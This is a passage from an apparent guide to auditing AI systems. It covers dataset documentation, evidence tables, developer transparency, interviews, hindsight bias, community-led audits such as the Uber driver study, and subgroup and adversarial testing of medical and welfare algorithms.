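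Bandy and Vincent worked through every question in the datasheet template, kept the ones they thought irrelevant and explained why, and marked the ones they added. They compared three collections: the original files, a 2020 replacement called BookCorpusOpen, and data they gathered on all the books listed on Smashwords. The makers no longer offered the original files to the public, so Bandy and Vincent downloaded them from the makers' website through a security flaw, which they reported. A commissioned auditor shouldn't obtain data this way, and wouldn't need to with a proper agreement.

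The audit first showed that the reported total of 11,038 books was wrong, because only 7,185 were unique. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. The dataset's makers had also described a minimum length of 20,000 words, yet 655 files were shorter than that and 98 were empty. Anyone with the files could have discovered all this in an afternoon, yet the number 11,038 kept circulating for years.

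The licences were a more serious problem. BookCorpus stated no copyright restrictions, but many of the books did. One sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurred 111 times, a similar one occurred 109 times, and there were hundreds of other variants. Bandy and Vincent concluded that, on a plain reading, distributing the dataset broke these restrictions. They left the legal question to copyright experts, since American courts have sometimes treated comparable copying as fair use. The books' authors had neither agreed to the collection nor been told about it. One told *The Guardian* in 2016 that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". Authors also could not easily reverse a decision to offer a book free. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the unique books to current listings and found that 323 now cost money, $930.18 in total,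 though the dataset still contained their full text.

Romance novels made up about a quarter of the books by the makers' own count, a much larger share than in BookCorpusOpen. Some contained explicit sex and carried a warning for adult readers, but users of a language model trained on them would not see that warning. About 984,000 sentences, or 1.3% of the total, contained a word from a common list of obscenities. A random sample of these ranged from mild swearing to pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs. Many authors had also left their email addresses in the text.

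Bandy and Vincent wrote "Unknown" for who had collected the books, what those people were paid, when they did it, and whether they kept the raw files. They wrote "Likely no" for ethical review, because the makers don't mention any in their paper. They also suggested that the 20,000-word minimum probably came from the Smashwords site's filter for books "Over 20K words". This is a good guess, and an auditor should label it as one. The makers gave a different reason in their paper, that shorter stories might be noisier, and both reasons could be true.

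One of their estimates shows why a reconstruction should include its calculations. They estimated the number of authors at about 3,490 by multiplying the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords by the number of unique books. The printed calculation transposes two digits, using 7,815 books instead of the 7,185 reported elsewhere. The correct count gives an estimate of about 3,210. The error changes nothing important, but readers can find it only because they printed the calculation.

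Bandy and Vincent recovered nearly all their findings from the data, and the gaps that remained were almost all about people's conduct and reasons. An auditor of an old system should therefore secure the data and model files early, even if the owner offers extensive documentation instead. Files can be uncertain evidence too. Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that theirs were the version used to train BERT, and some empty files may be books that the makers removed later. However, the files matched many of the published statistics, so a very different version is unlikely.

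The findings were slow to reach the dataset's users. In July 2023, *Updating the dataset structure and considerations for using the data* (Yalagach, 2023) proposed adding them to the BookCorpus page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A maintainer accepted the change in May 2024, though the page still listed the licence as "unknown" that summer. The page now gives the count of 7,185 unique books.

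### Building an evidence table

Bandy and Vincent were honest to write "Unknown" and "Likely no", but an auditor who has to defend a verdict needs a more systematic method. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case starts with a claim, gives the evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. In an ethics-based audit, the claims can be the baseline's checkable statements or the owner's assertions about the system.

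An evidence table puts each claim in a row and adds a status for each piece of evidence:

- **Recorded at the time:** someone made the record when the decision was made, and the auditor can confirm the date.
- **Reconstructed later:** someone remembered or inferred it afterwards. The auditor notes who did so, when, and from what.
- **Unrecoverable:** the auditor has asked everyone likely to hold the record and nobody can supply it. The auditor notes where they looked.

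Suppose a county office screens applications for housing benefit with a system that scores each one for risk of fraud. Applications that score 0.7 or more go to an investigator, which delays payment by several weeks. A supplier trained the system in 2022 on the office's old case files, and an audit begins in February 2026. The office makes five claims. (The whole example is invented.)

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Status |
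|---|---|---|---|
| The system never refuses an application by itself | The approved purpose and the software settings should both rule it out | Purpose statement and settings file, both from 2022, allow only referral to an investigator | Recorded at the time |
| Applicants knew the office might reuse their files | The office told people about data use on the application form | Forms from 2017 to 2021 don't mention reuse | Recorded at the time; contradicts the claim |
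| "Fraud" in the training data means proven fraud | The labels should match the final rulings | No labelling instructions survive; the auditor compared 200 randomly chosen "fraud" files with the rulings | Reconstructed later; contradicts the claim |
| The office chose 0.7 to spare honest applicants a delay | The reason should appear in records from when the office set the cut-off | Settings file from 2022 shows 0.7, the supplier's default; a memo from March 2026 gives the reason | Cut-off recorded at the time; reason reconstructed later |
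| The supplier tested the system's errors for disabled applicants | A test would leave a report or an invoice | The supplier has closed; neither the office nor the liquidator has any trace of a test | Unrecoverable |

People are tempted to skip the argument column, but it's where weak reasoning shows up. In the second row, the forms can show that applicants didn't know about the data use only if the office didn't tell them about it elsewhere, so the auditor should first look for letters, leaflets and old versions of the website.

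For the third row, suppose that in 58 of the 200 files, the applicant won on appeal or the office later found that it had made the mistake. Then 29% of the "fraud" labels in the sample were wrong, and the share across all the files is probably between 23% and 35%. The supplier had trained the model partly on investigators' suspicions as a proxy for fraud. The auditor can recover that decision from the files, although nobody wrote it down and perhaps nobody noticed making it.

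A record from the time can also mislead an auditor about how staff used the system. The purpose statement in the first row shows what the office intended in 2022, and the settings show what the software allowed, but neither shows whether busy staff came to treat a high score as a refusal. The auditor should claim only what these documents support and use interviews to learn about the staff's habits.

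The new test in the last row can measure how the system treats disabled applicants today, but it can't show what the supplier knew in 2022, which matters if the auditor is trying to determine who should have prevented the harm.

### How much developers publish

If the county office had built its system on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other organisations adapt, the auditor might have only the developer's published documents for that part. These documents often disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 pieces of information they disclosed. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

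The gaps are largest in the information an auditor needs to reconstruct the early decisions. Companies scored 15% on average for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Without IBM, which scored full marks, the average would be about 8%. Companies averaged 31% on how they acquired the data, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed. They disclosed far more about what users may and may not do with a model, averaging 69% on acceptable use policies.

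Published test results are more common, but they are hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, while only four had assessed the risks before release and reported the results at release. Two published the code and prompts needed to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so an auditor can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Every company published a change log, but six published no protocol for naming and retiring versions, which makes it harder to establish which model a system was using on a given day.

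More recent reports show little improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable models it examined with downloadable weights came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

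It is harder to say whether documentation is getting worse. The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford HAI reports as a decline in transparency, but the drop probably overstates the change. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, introduced 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted reports on themselves, compared with seven of the 13 in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

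The index measures what companies publish, and they may hold much more in private. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or added information on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. An auditor can likewise send the owner a list of apparently missing records before writing about them.

Wan and colleagues also tested an AI agent on finding documents from six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company, and the human team found more than the agent on eight. The agent did best with facts scattered across many web pages, such as usage policies. It did worse on training data and computing, where the answer tended to be deep in one long document, and it sometimes returned irrelevant passages that looked right. It ran on Claude 4, a 2025 model,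 and newer agents are likely to do better. Auditors should still read the few most important documents themselves.

### Records written after the decision

The March 2026 memo in the county example has an obvious problem, since its author wrote it a month after the audit began, but real cases are seldom so clear. An auditor should be suspicious when many files date from the same week, when a document supposedly from 2022 uses the wording of the audit's baseline or mentions something that happened in 2024, or when an important decision has left no drafts, comments or replies. Email attachments, backups and the software's version history can help establish the true date. A late date on a file proves little by itself, because copying or exporting the file can reset the date.

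A late document can be useful if its writer is open about when and how they wrote it. Bandy and Vincent's datasheet was years late, but its readers can see which answers are guesses. The county memo would have been acceptable as evidence of what its author remembered in 2026. It is misleading only when the office presents it as the reason for a choice made in 2022.

People can also give a false reason without meaning to. Once a team knows that a choice turned out well, its members can easily believe they made it to get that result. The auditor can check whether the reason depends on facts nobody had at the time, and whether anyone mentioned it in messages before the decision. In the county's case, 0.7 was the supplier's default, which suggests that nobody chose it, but the auditor should ask whether someone considered the default and kept it.

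Documents from the time tend to describe only the option the team chose. Drawing on earlier studies of scientists at work, Wu (2024) writes in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* that reports and documentation usually contain "purified accounts" of decisions, which leave out the false starts and arguments. An auditor who arrives later may therefore never learn which alternatives the team had for an ethically contested choice, or why it chose as it did. This matters because an auditor would judge a harm differently if the team had rejected a safer option to save two weeks.

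Wu concludes that interviews and documents gathered afterwards are not enough, and proposes an ethnographic audit trail, for which an observer takes notes while developers work. An auditor cannot create this trail for a system that has already been built, but some rejected options leave traces, such as abandoned branches in the code, test results for models that never went live, losing bids from other suppliers, and budget requests that managers refused. If a file describes a difficult choice and mentions only one option, the auditor should ask what other options the team considered. A design history file, in which a team records its decisions as it goes, makes this search much easier.

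The last common failure is that the records exist but belong to somebody else, as AstraZeneca's auditors found when they asked about the data behind purchased systems. Often the first sign is that an owner answers a question about its own system with a supplier's brochure or model card. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a software bill of materials, a list of a system's components. With one, an auditor at least knows which suppliers to ask. Wan and colleagues generally give a company credit if it admits that it lacks a piece of information and names the party that holds it, or explains the contract that forbids disclosure. An auditor could ask the same of an owner and enter the answer in the evidence table. The answer would not prove the underlying claim, but it would show whether the owner has checked what information it lacks.

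### What a missing record can prove

When the county office can't produce a report of a test for disabled applicants, the supplier may never have run one. It may also have run the test and lost the report, deleted it under a routine retention policy, or kept it from the office because the results were bad. The auditor can fairly write that "the office could not show that anyone tested the system for disabled applicants", but would need further evidence to write that nobody tested it or that someone hid the results.

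How much a missing record proves depends on how likely it was to survive. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier ran the test, then finds no report of it. If the supplier kept 90% of its test reports, the missing report lowers that chance to about 9%. If it kept only half, the chance falls to 33%, which is too high to support an accusation that it skipped the test. The auditor will rarely have exact figures, but can check whether the supplier's rules required such a report and whether reports on similar projects survive.

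By this standard, Bandy and Vincent's answer of "Likely no" on ethical review has only modest support, because a short conference paper could easily leave out a review that took place.

Scoring schemes tend to obscure these differences. *AI Data Development* (2025) has a scorecard for dataset documentation that gives 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. The scorecard is quick to use and makes datasets easy to compare. But a missing purpose statement gets −1 whether it was never written or was later lost, and adding up the points lets a well-written purpose make up for missing consent records. Reporting each gap separately, with its likely cause, is safer for an ethics-based audit.

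A gap in the records can itself be a failing. If the baseline requires the owner to keep test reports, losing them breaches the baseline even if the tests went well, and the auditor should report the loss as a failure of accountability. The finding would be more serious if the log showed that someone deleted the reports after learning of the audit, but the auditor should first check whether an automatic deletion was due that week.

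## Gathering evidence from developers, users and affected people

Some of the information an auditor needs is never written down. Developers can describe the options they rejected, which their reports usually leave out. The staff who use a system know its workarounds, and affected people know how a wrong decision harmed them and how their appeals went. In the invented county office, the settings file shows that a score of 0.7 sends an application to an investigator. A caseworker might add that colleagues type in a guess when the form rejects a blank income field, and an applicant might say that she won her appeal a month after losing her flat.

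Interviews can also change how an auditor reads a document. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum) describes the Eticas Foundation's audit of RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Prison workers who supplied its information told the auditors that they didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its estimates. An auditor who had heard this would find little reassurance in a written rule that staff may overrule a score.

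### The map of a sepsis project

In *The algorithm journey map*, Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024) show how much an auditor can learn from developers. They reconstructed the history of Sepsis Watch, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at Duke University Health System in the United States. They held 20 interviews with the six members of the hospital's innovation team who had worked on the system, including a data scientist, a data engineer and the programme's director. The interviews were unscripted, but everyone answered the same basic questions: who took part, what work they did, what they decided, what information they used, and which decisions they should have considered but didn't.

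The result is a set of diagrams with a lane for each person or department, showing who did the work and who approved it. The diagrams run from a competition for ideas in 2015 through development to the system's introduction in the emergency department, and a separate chart covers maintenance. Dotted circles mark the path the team didn't take at each decision, and light bulbs mark what the interviewees would do differently.

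Several of these details would be hard to find in the finished system. The designers had planned to plot each patient's risk over time, but dropped the graph because they feared that nurses would treat the trend as a warning in itself. Doctors on the project expected nobody to use the system in intensive care, so the team cut off each patient's data at the transfer there. That choice later made it hard to extend the system to general wards, and the team had to start a new project to do it. The team also consulted the nurses who would use the system, but sought approval mainly from senior doctors. It learned only as the launch approached that senior nurses had to provide staff and training.

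Patients had no part at any step. The interviewees regretted leaving out the senior nurses, but none suggested including patients, even when asked what they would have done differently. One likely reason is that leaving out the nurses had made the launch harder, while leaving out patients had caused the team no trouble. Asking people what they overlooked mostly brings up omissions that have already caused them problems.

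The choice of interviewees made this gap harder to fill. All six came from the innovation team, whose institute was also among those behind the study, so the map has no first-hand account from a nurse or a patient. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that such maps can amplify existing power structures. They also found the work too laborious to recommend for every system. An auditor with less time could map only the ethically contested decisions and hold some of the interviews with people outside the team.

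### Finding who is missing

To find the gaps, the auditor can trace one decision and list, for each step, who supplies the information, who acts on it, who bears the result and who can overturn it. The auditor then crosses off everyone who has already given evidence. In the county example, the remaining names might include the investigators, an advice centre that helps with appeals, and landlords waiting for rent. They should also include applicants who gave up during the delay. These applicants are easy to miss because they may never have complained.

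Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend a similar map of everyone involved with a system, and suggest adding a map of who has power over whom. The second map helps because a list can include every group and still consist mostly of the people in charge.

Invitations can skew the list further. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups on medical AI at the Texas Medical Center, a complex of more than 60 institutions. They found candidates through hospital and university websites, lists of speakers at AI conferences, and patient advocacy groups. They contacted 79, 53 and 41 people for the three groups, of whom 8, 3 and 8 took part. Both patient advocates were in the last group, so none took part in the discussions of how teams develop and use AI. An auditor should publish figures like these, because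 a total of 19 participants doesn't show how few of those invited took part or which discussions lacked patient advocates.

Affected people may not know that they are affected. In the RisCanvi study, the people whom the system affected most directly were the least aware that it existed, so a poster asking for "people assessed by RisCanvi" would have missed many of them. Asking about the decision, such as a refused prison leave or a late housing payment, and checking afterwards whether the system played a part works better. Eticas relied on organisations that people already trusted. A prisoners' rights group found participants and helped conduct the RisCanvi interviews, and a Down syndrome association recruited volunteers for an audit of an insurer's facial recognition system. Such organisations have their own priorities and know some members better than others, so the auditor should also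 look for participants another way, such as through a random sample of case files.

### How to run the interviews

The auditor should interview people separately, without their managers. Owners tend to steer the account of their own system, as the Z-Inspection team found, and a junior developer is unlikely to contradict a director in the same interview. It is also better evidence if three people independently remember someone proposing a safer option than if they agree with one account in a group interview.

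Each interview should begin with free recall, in which the person tells the story from the beginning, in their own words, before seeing any documents. Developers can then answer the questions from the Duke study. The auditor can ask users to walk through the last case they handled, since asking "Do you follow the procedure?" encourages them to say yes. Affected people can start with the decision and what they did about it. The auditor should bring out emails, screenshots or letters only after hearing these accounts. Documents may help the person correct a date or remember something, but they can also suggest an answer the person didn't have, so the auditor should keep the first account in the notes and record any changes separately.

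After the first round, the auditor puts everyone's events and the dated documents on one timeline and asks each person to correct it. At Duke, the researchers refined their map in repeated meetings with the project's leaders. This probably made the map more accurate, but it also gave the leaders more influence over the final version than anyone else. People lower down should get the same chance to suggest changes, and the timeline shouldn't reveal who supplied which event.

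People who speak openly may need protection. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, observed a technical team in a large European city using the city's own ethics toolkit. Working with the toolkit made people less sure who was responsible for what and left them anxious and vulnerable, which neither the toolkit's designers nor the city had planned for. Auditors ask similar questions in interviews, often after someone has been harmed, so the distress could well be greater. The auditor should get the owner's written promise not to punish anyone for taking part, and interviewees should be able to skip a question or withdraw a statement before publication.

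If a six-person team has only one data engineer, leaving out names isn't enough to hide who that person is. Rattay and colleagues left the city unnamed for this reason. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise also removing workplaces and occupations, and getting written consent on a form that states what the auditor will collect, how long they will keep it and who will see it. Applicants who depend on the county for rent should also know that the auditor, not the office, holds the list of names. Paying people for their time is fair, and the Texas researchers offered $75 for 90 minutes.

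Finally, the auditor should keep a record of disagreements instead of blending them into one account. Suppose a former engineer at the county's defunct supplier remembers warning the office about the 0.7 cut-off, while the office's manager remembers no warning. The auditor should record both versions, who was in a position to know, and what evidence could settle the matter, such as the engineer's old emails. Until that evidence turns up, both statements go into the evidence table as "reconstructed later". Some disagreements are about values, which such evidence can't settle. In Texas, clinicians and patient advocates differed over whether patients should be told when AI plays a part in their care. The auditor has to judge such a question against the baseline, and should also report the views of the side they decide against.

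### Hindsight bias

Even honest witnesses have trouble remembering what they could have known before things went wrong. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) describes three experiments on this tendency, now called hindsight bias.

In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group was told no outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account. Fischhoff ran this design six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable than students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points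 on average. In one version, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The account included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

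The other two experiments come closer to an audit. In the second, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, much as a developer does when an auditor asks what the team could have foreseen. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other people had answered. Those in roughly the auditor's position, who had read an outcome but were told that the others hadn't, still gave it 8.7 points more than those who had read none. Neither effect was significantly smaller than the one in the first experiment.

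Fischhoff suggests that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know about the event, so they struggle to imagine it going differently. A developer who now knows that the fraud labels were wrong may remember the one email that questioned them and forget the nine other worries the team discussed that week. The auditor, reading the same email, may conclude that the danger was obvious. Self-interest can cause the opposite error, since someone who fears blame has reason to insist that nobody could have known, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

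The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate the study, lists one success, which had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect, and two failures. It would therefore be a mistake to correct anyone's memory by ten points. The participants in the experiments also read short passages about events they had no part in, while developers lived through the events they recall. But in a related study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

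Warning interviewees about the bias probably won't be enough, since *I knew it all along* reports that it persisted in a 1977 study even when people knew about it and tried to avoid it. A better method is to recreate Fischhoff's uninformed group by giving the 2022 design documents, with later clues removed, to a few specialists who don't know what happened and asking which problems they would expect. If most of them question the fraud labels, the auditor has some basis for calling the fault foreseeable. If none do, the auditor should hesitate to write that the team should have known. The specialists may still have learned things since 2022 that the team couldn't have known, so they should give a reason for each prediction.

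### An audit led by Uber drivers

In the interviews described so far, the auditor chooses the questions, but in a user-led or community-led audit the participants choose at least some of them and may also collect the evidence. Experts usually still help. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites research showing that people without technical training can lead large investigations if they have help forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and presenting the results. In Eticas's procedure, the community and the auditor pick the system together, check what data they can legally get, agree on the methods, and then collect and analyse the evidence.

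For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked for two years with British Uber drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents them. Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid. One driver who complained about the gap between fares and pay recalled, "They just blocked me, they shut it down."

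Under data protection law, people can demand a copy of the information a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, 258 drivers did so and contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The researchers showed early graphs to 15 drivers and used their reactions and suspicions to help decide what to measure.

| What drivers suspected | What the records showed |
|---|---|
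| Uber takes more than 25% | Its mean share stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and it took over half of some fares |
| Hourly pay is worse | Counting waiting time and adjusting for inflation, it fell from £22.20 to £19.06 in the year after the change |
| Drivers wait longer for work | In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers |
| Nobody can predict pay any more | Trips from 2022 were useless for predicting pay in 2023, but trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well |
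| Refusing jobs leads to worse treatment | Drivers whose pay held up accepted somewhat more jobs, but the difference was small and its cause unclear |

The first row shows why the two sides had disagreed. Uber had said that its share was stable on average, and the mean supports this. But Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on others, so the average did not show what many drivers had noticed. Of the 114 drivers with records from both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

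The drivers also affected the baseline used to measure pay. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job, but a British employment tribunal had also counted the time spent waiting for one. From 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. One driver called the graph that included waiting "the real line". An auditor who accepted Uber's definition would have calculated pay correctly but missed much of the drivers' complaint.

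The study's 258 volunteers came from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK and may have had more grievances than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also can't tell how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides were changing too. Their evidence that Uber's share of the fare varies from trip to trip is much stronger, since that share was fixed under the old system.

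### What participants notice and what they miss

Several studies report that users find problems experts overlook. For example, *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) cites earlier research in which users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. These results don't show, however, that users are better auditors in general.

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) had 21 people audit a search engine that the researchers had built from Wikipedia articles. When participants searched for "famous doctor", an AI ranking model's results earned a perfect score on one standard measure of relevance, but participants noticed that the results were mostly European men. The score couldn't have shown this, because it measures only whether relevant pages come first. An expert who had counted the men and women would have found the same imbalance,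 so the participants' contribution was to ask who appeared in the results.

The participants did worse with a fault that the researchers had planted. The researchers added a few words to the Wikipedia biography of a woman named Helen Keaney, which raised the page from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. The participants had seen the AI model do well earlier and had come to trust it. They initially accepted the results, and questioned the biography only after several prompts to look more closely. A technical auditor who compared the altered page with the original would have caught the change at once.

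Participants can also be wrong about causes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that they may reason from folk theories of how a system works, and that they often disagree. For example, a driver who gets no offers after refusing two jobs may think the system is punishing him. He may be right, or it may be a quiet hour. The auditor should treat the lack of offers as evidence and test whether the refusals caused it.

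Participants may also agree because of how the organisers ran the session. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which 16 people used structured worksheets to analyse AI harms to queer communities in 30 minutes. According to the study, the worksheets may have led different groups to similar findings. An auditor can reduce this effect by having participants start with a blank page and handing out the worksheet later. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI, so people new to these systems might have raised other concerns.

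Discussion among participants can make their reports more useful. In *WeAudit* (2025), users posted their findings about image generators on a forum, and 17 of them wrote 62 comments on 43 reports. All the industry practitioners who reviewed the material found that the comments added insights they could act on. Some users preferred commenting to running tests themselves, which suggests that an audit should offer more than one way to take part.

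### When consultation is token

A serious objection to consulting people after a system is built is that little can change by then, so the owner appears to have listened without changing anything. In the search engine study, one participant compared filtering the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Rezk and colleagues warn that letting people see a fault without letting them contest or correct it can create an "illusion of accountability". Taking part may also use up participants' time and distress them, and the owner can later cite their attendance as if it were approval.

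The best argument for gathering evidence after a system is in use is that only then can people describe harms they have experienced. Nobody could have measured how dynamic pricing affected drivers' pay before it was introduced. People can object to a plan in advance, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when the city consulted them about a fraud-detection model, but at that stage they are predicting harm. Once a system has left someone without rent money for five weeks, that person can report the amount, the dates and which office didn't respond.

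This is a good reason to listen to people late, but a consultation is worth holding only if it can change at least one decision that matters to the people taking part. Rewording the leaflet that announces the delay wouldn't be enough, but the decision need not concern the model. The county could raise the cut-off, pay applicants while it investigates them, speed up appeals, reopen old cases, compensate people for wrongful delays or stop using the system.

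Before inviting anyone, the auditor can test whether the consultation could change anything. The set-up phase has already produced a list of open decisions. The owner should mark which of them the consultation may change, name the person who will decide, and promise a reply with reasons by a certain date. If the owner refuses to consider withdrawing the system, the auditor should say so in the invitation, and people can then decide whether the remaining choices are worth their time.

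Participants may have other ways to use the results. Uber had promised the drivers nothing, but Worker Info Exchange used the findings in its campaigns and called on British city governments to publish better data on ride-hailing companies. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend planning an audit around an action the community could take, such as a lawsuit or a campaign for a new policy. If neither the owner nor anyone else is likely to act, the auditor should cancel the consultation. Individuals may still want to put their experience on record, and the auditor should tell them beforehand that doing so will probably change nothing for them.

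## Testing a finished or partly built system

An auditor can learn from documents and interviews what people decided, remember and experienced, but has to test the system to find out what it does. Which test to use depends on how much of the system exists and where the suspected fault comes from.

### Three sources of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three sources of bias. Preexisting bias was in society's institutions or attitudes before anyone built the system. Technical bias comes from design choices and the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, perhaps because the users differ from those the designers had in mind, or because society has changed since.

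| Possible finding | Source | Earliest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending understates how ill some patients are | Already in society | Data alone: compare spending with diagnoses and blood tests |
| "Fraud" labels include people who later won their appeals | Already in society | Data alone: compare labels with final rulings |
| A model recognises a disease by signs of its treatment | Technical choice | Prototype: compare treated with untreated patients |
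| A cut-off flags more honest people in one group | Technical choice | Prototype: run past cases through it |
| Staff treat a high score as proof | Emerges in use | After use begins: compare scores with decisions |
| The people using the service change | Emerges in use | After use begins: compare new cases with the training data |

With data alone, an auditor can check who is missing, compare labels with an independent source, and see whether a seemingly neutral detail such as postcode is closely linked to ethnicity. With a prototype, the auditor can also measure errors and change one input at a time to see the effect. Staff can try the prototype too, but they may behave differently when real applicants are waiting.

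A single fault can have two sources, such as existing unequal access to health care and someone's decision to use spending as the quantity to predict. The auditor should look for the earliest test that could reveal such a fault rather than argue at length about how to label it.

### Error analysis, subgroup tests and adversarial tests

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the framework by Raji and colleagues for use in hospitals. Before running any tests, auditors map how the system fits into patients' care and list the ways it could fail. They rank these failures by how severe each would be, how often it might happen, and how easily staff would notice it. In the main example, an audit of a system that finds hip fractures on X-rays, the auditor scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, with a frequency of 1 meaning at most once in six months and 4 meaning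 several times a day. The ranking only helps the auditor decide what to test first. Liu and colleagues warn against setting a total score below which a system counts as safe.

Testing starts with error analysis. The auditor reviews the system's false alarms and missed cases one by one, alongside some cases it got right, and looks for what the errors have in common. Errors that would astonish a specialist, such as missing an obvious fracture, deserve particular attention. In the hip audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors. The auditor then labelled every such patient in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. The labelling was necessary because calculating the error rate also requires knowing how many abnormal hips the system judged correctly.

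In a subgroup test, the auditor compares results across groups. Some groups are easy to find because the data already record age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. At one clinic, the system correctly cleared 92.2% of the eyes that needed no referral, but in two population studies in Singapore it cleared only 73.3%.

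Other groups matter only for a particular task, and nobody may have labelled them. For example, one model was used to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Given one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, the model scored the first higher 87% of the time. The figure was 94% among images with drains and 77% among images without them. The model therefore did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whose doctors had already found the problem.

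Subgroup tests easily produce false leads. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, each on a different group, and the system treats all the groups alike, there is about a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. Small groups also give unstable results. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a subgroup result as a possible problem to confirm in a larger sample. An auditor should report how many groups they compared, including those where they found no problem.

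In an adversarial test, the auditor changes an input to see whether the output changes. Researchers ran several such tests on a model that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and showed that the position of a patient's shoulders and the marker for left or right could mislead it. In the invented county office, which scores housing benefit applications for fraud, the auditor could submit an application twice, changing only whether the applicant receives a disability benefit. If the score rises, the auditor knows that the disability benefit caused the increase.

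An unchanged score proves less than a changed one, because other facts on the form may still reveal the attribute being tested. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make this point in *The long road to fairer algorithms* about tests that change only a person's name. Few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to alter as a name, so these tests can underestimate discrimination.

These tests don't necessarily require the model's code. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the outputs. They also consider the full training data a low priority, because errors on training data often have little to do with errors in use. A description of the data can suggest which patients may be at risk. A hospital may therefore be able to test a system bought from a secretive supplier, although outputs alone may not explain why the system performs worse for a particular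 group.

### A health-risk score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could explain the disparity in the American health-risk score as well as measure it. They could do this because they had four things that outsiders rarely get together: the score's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it predicted, and records of patients' later health.

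The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Doctors received a prompt to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

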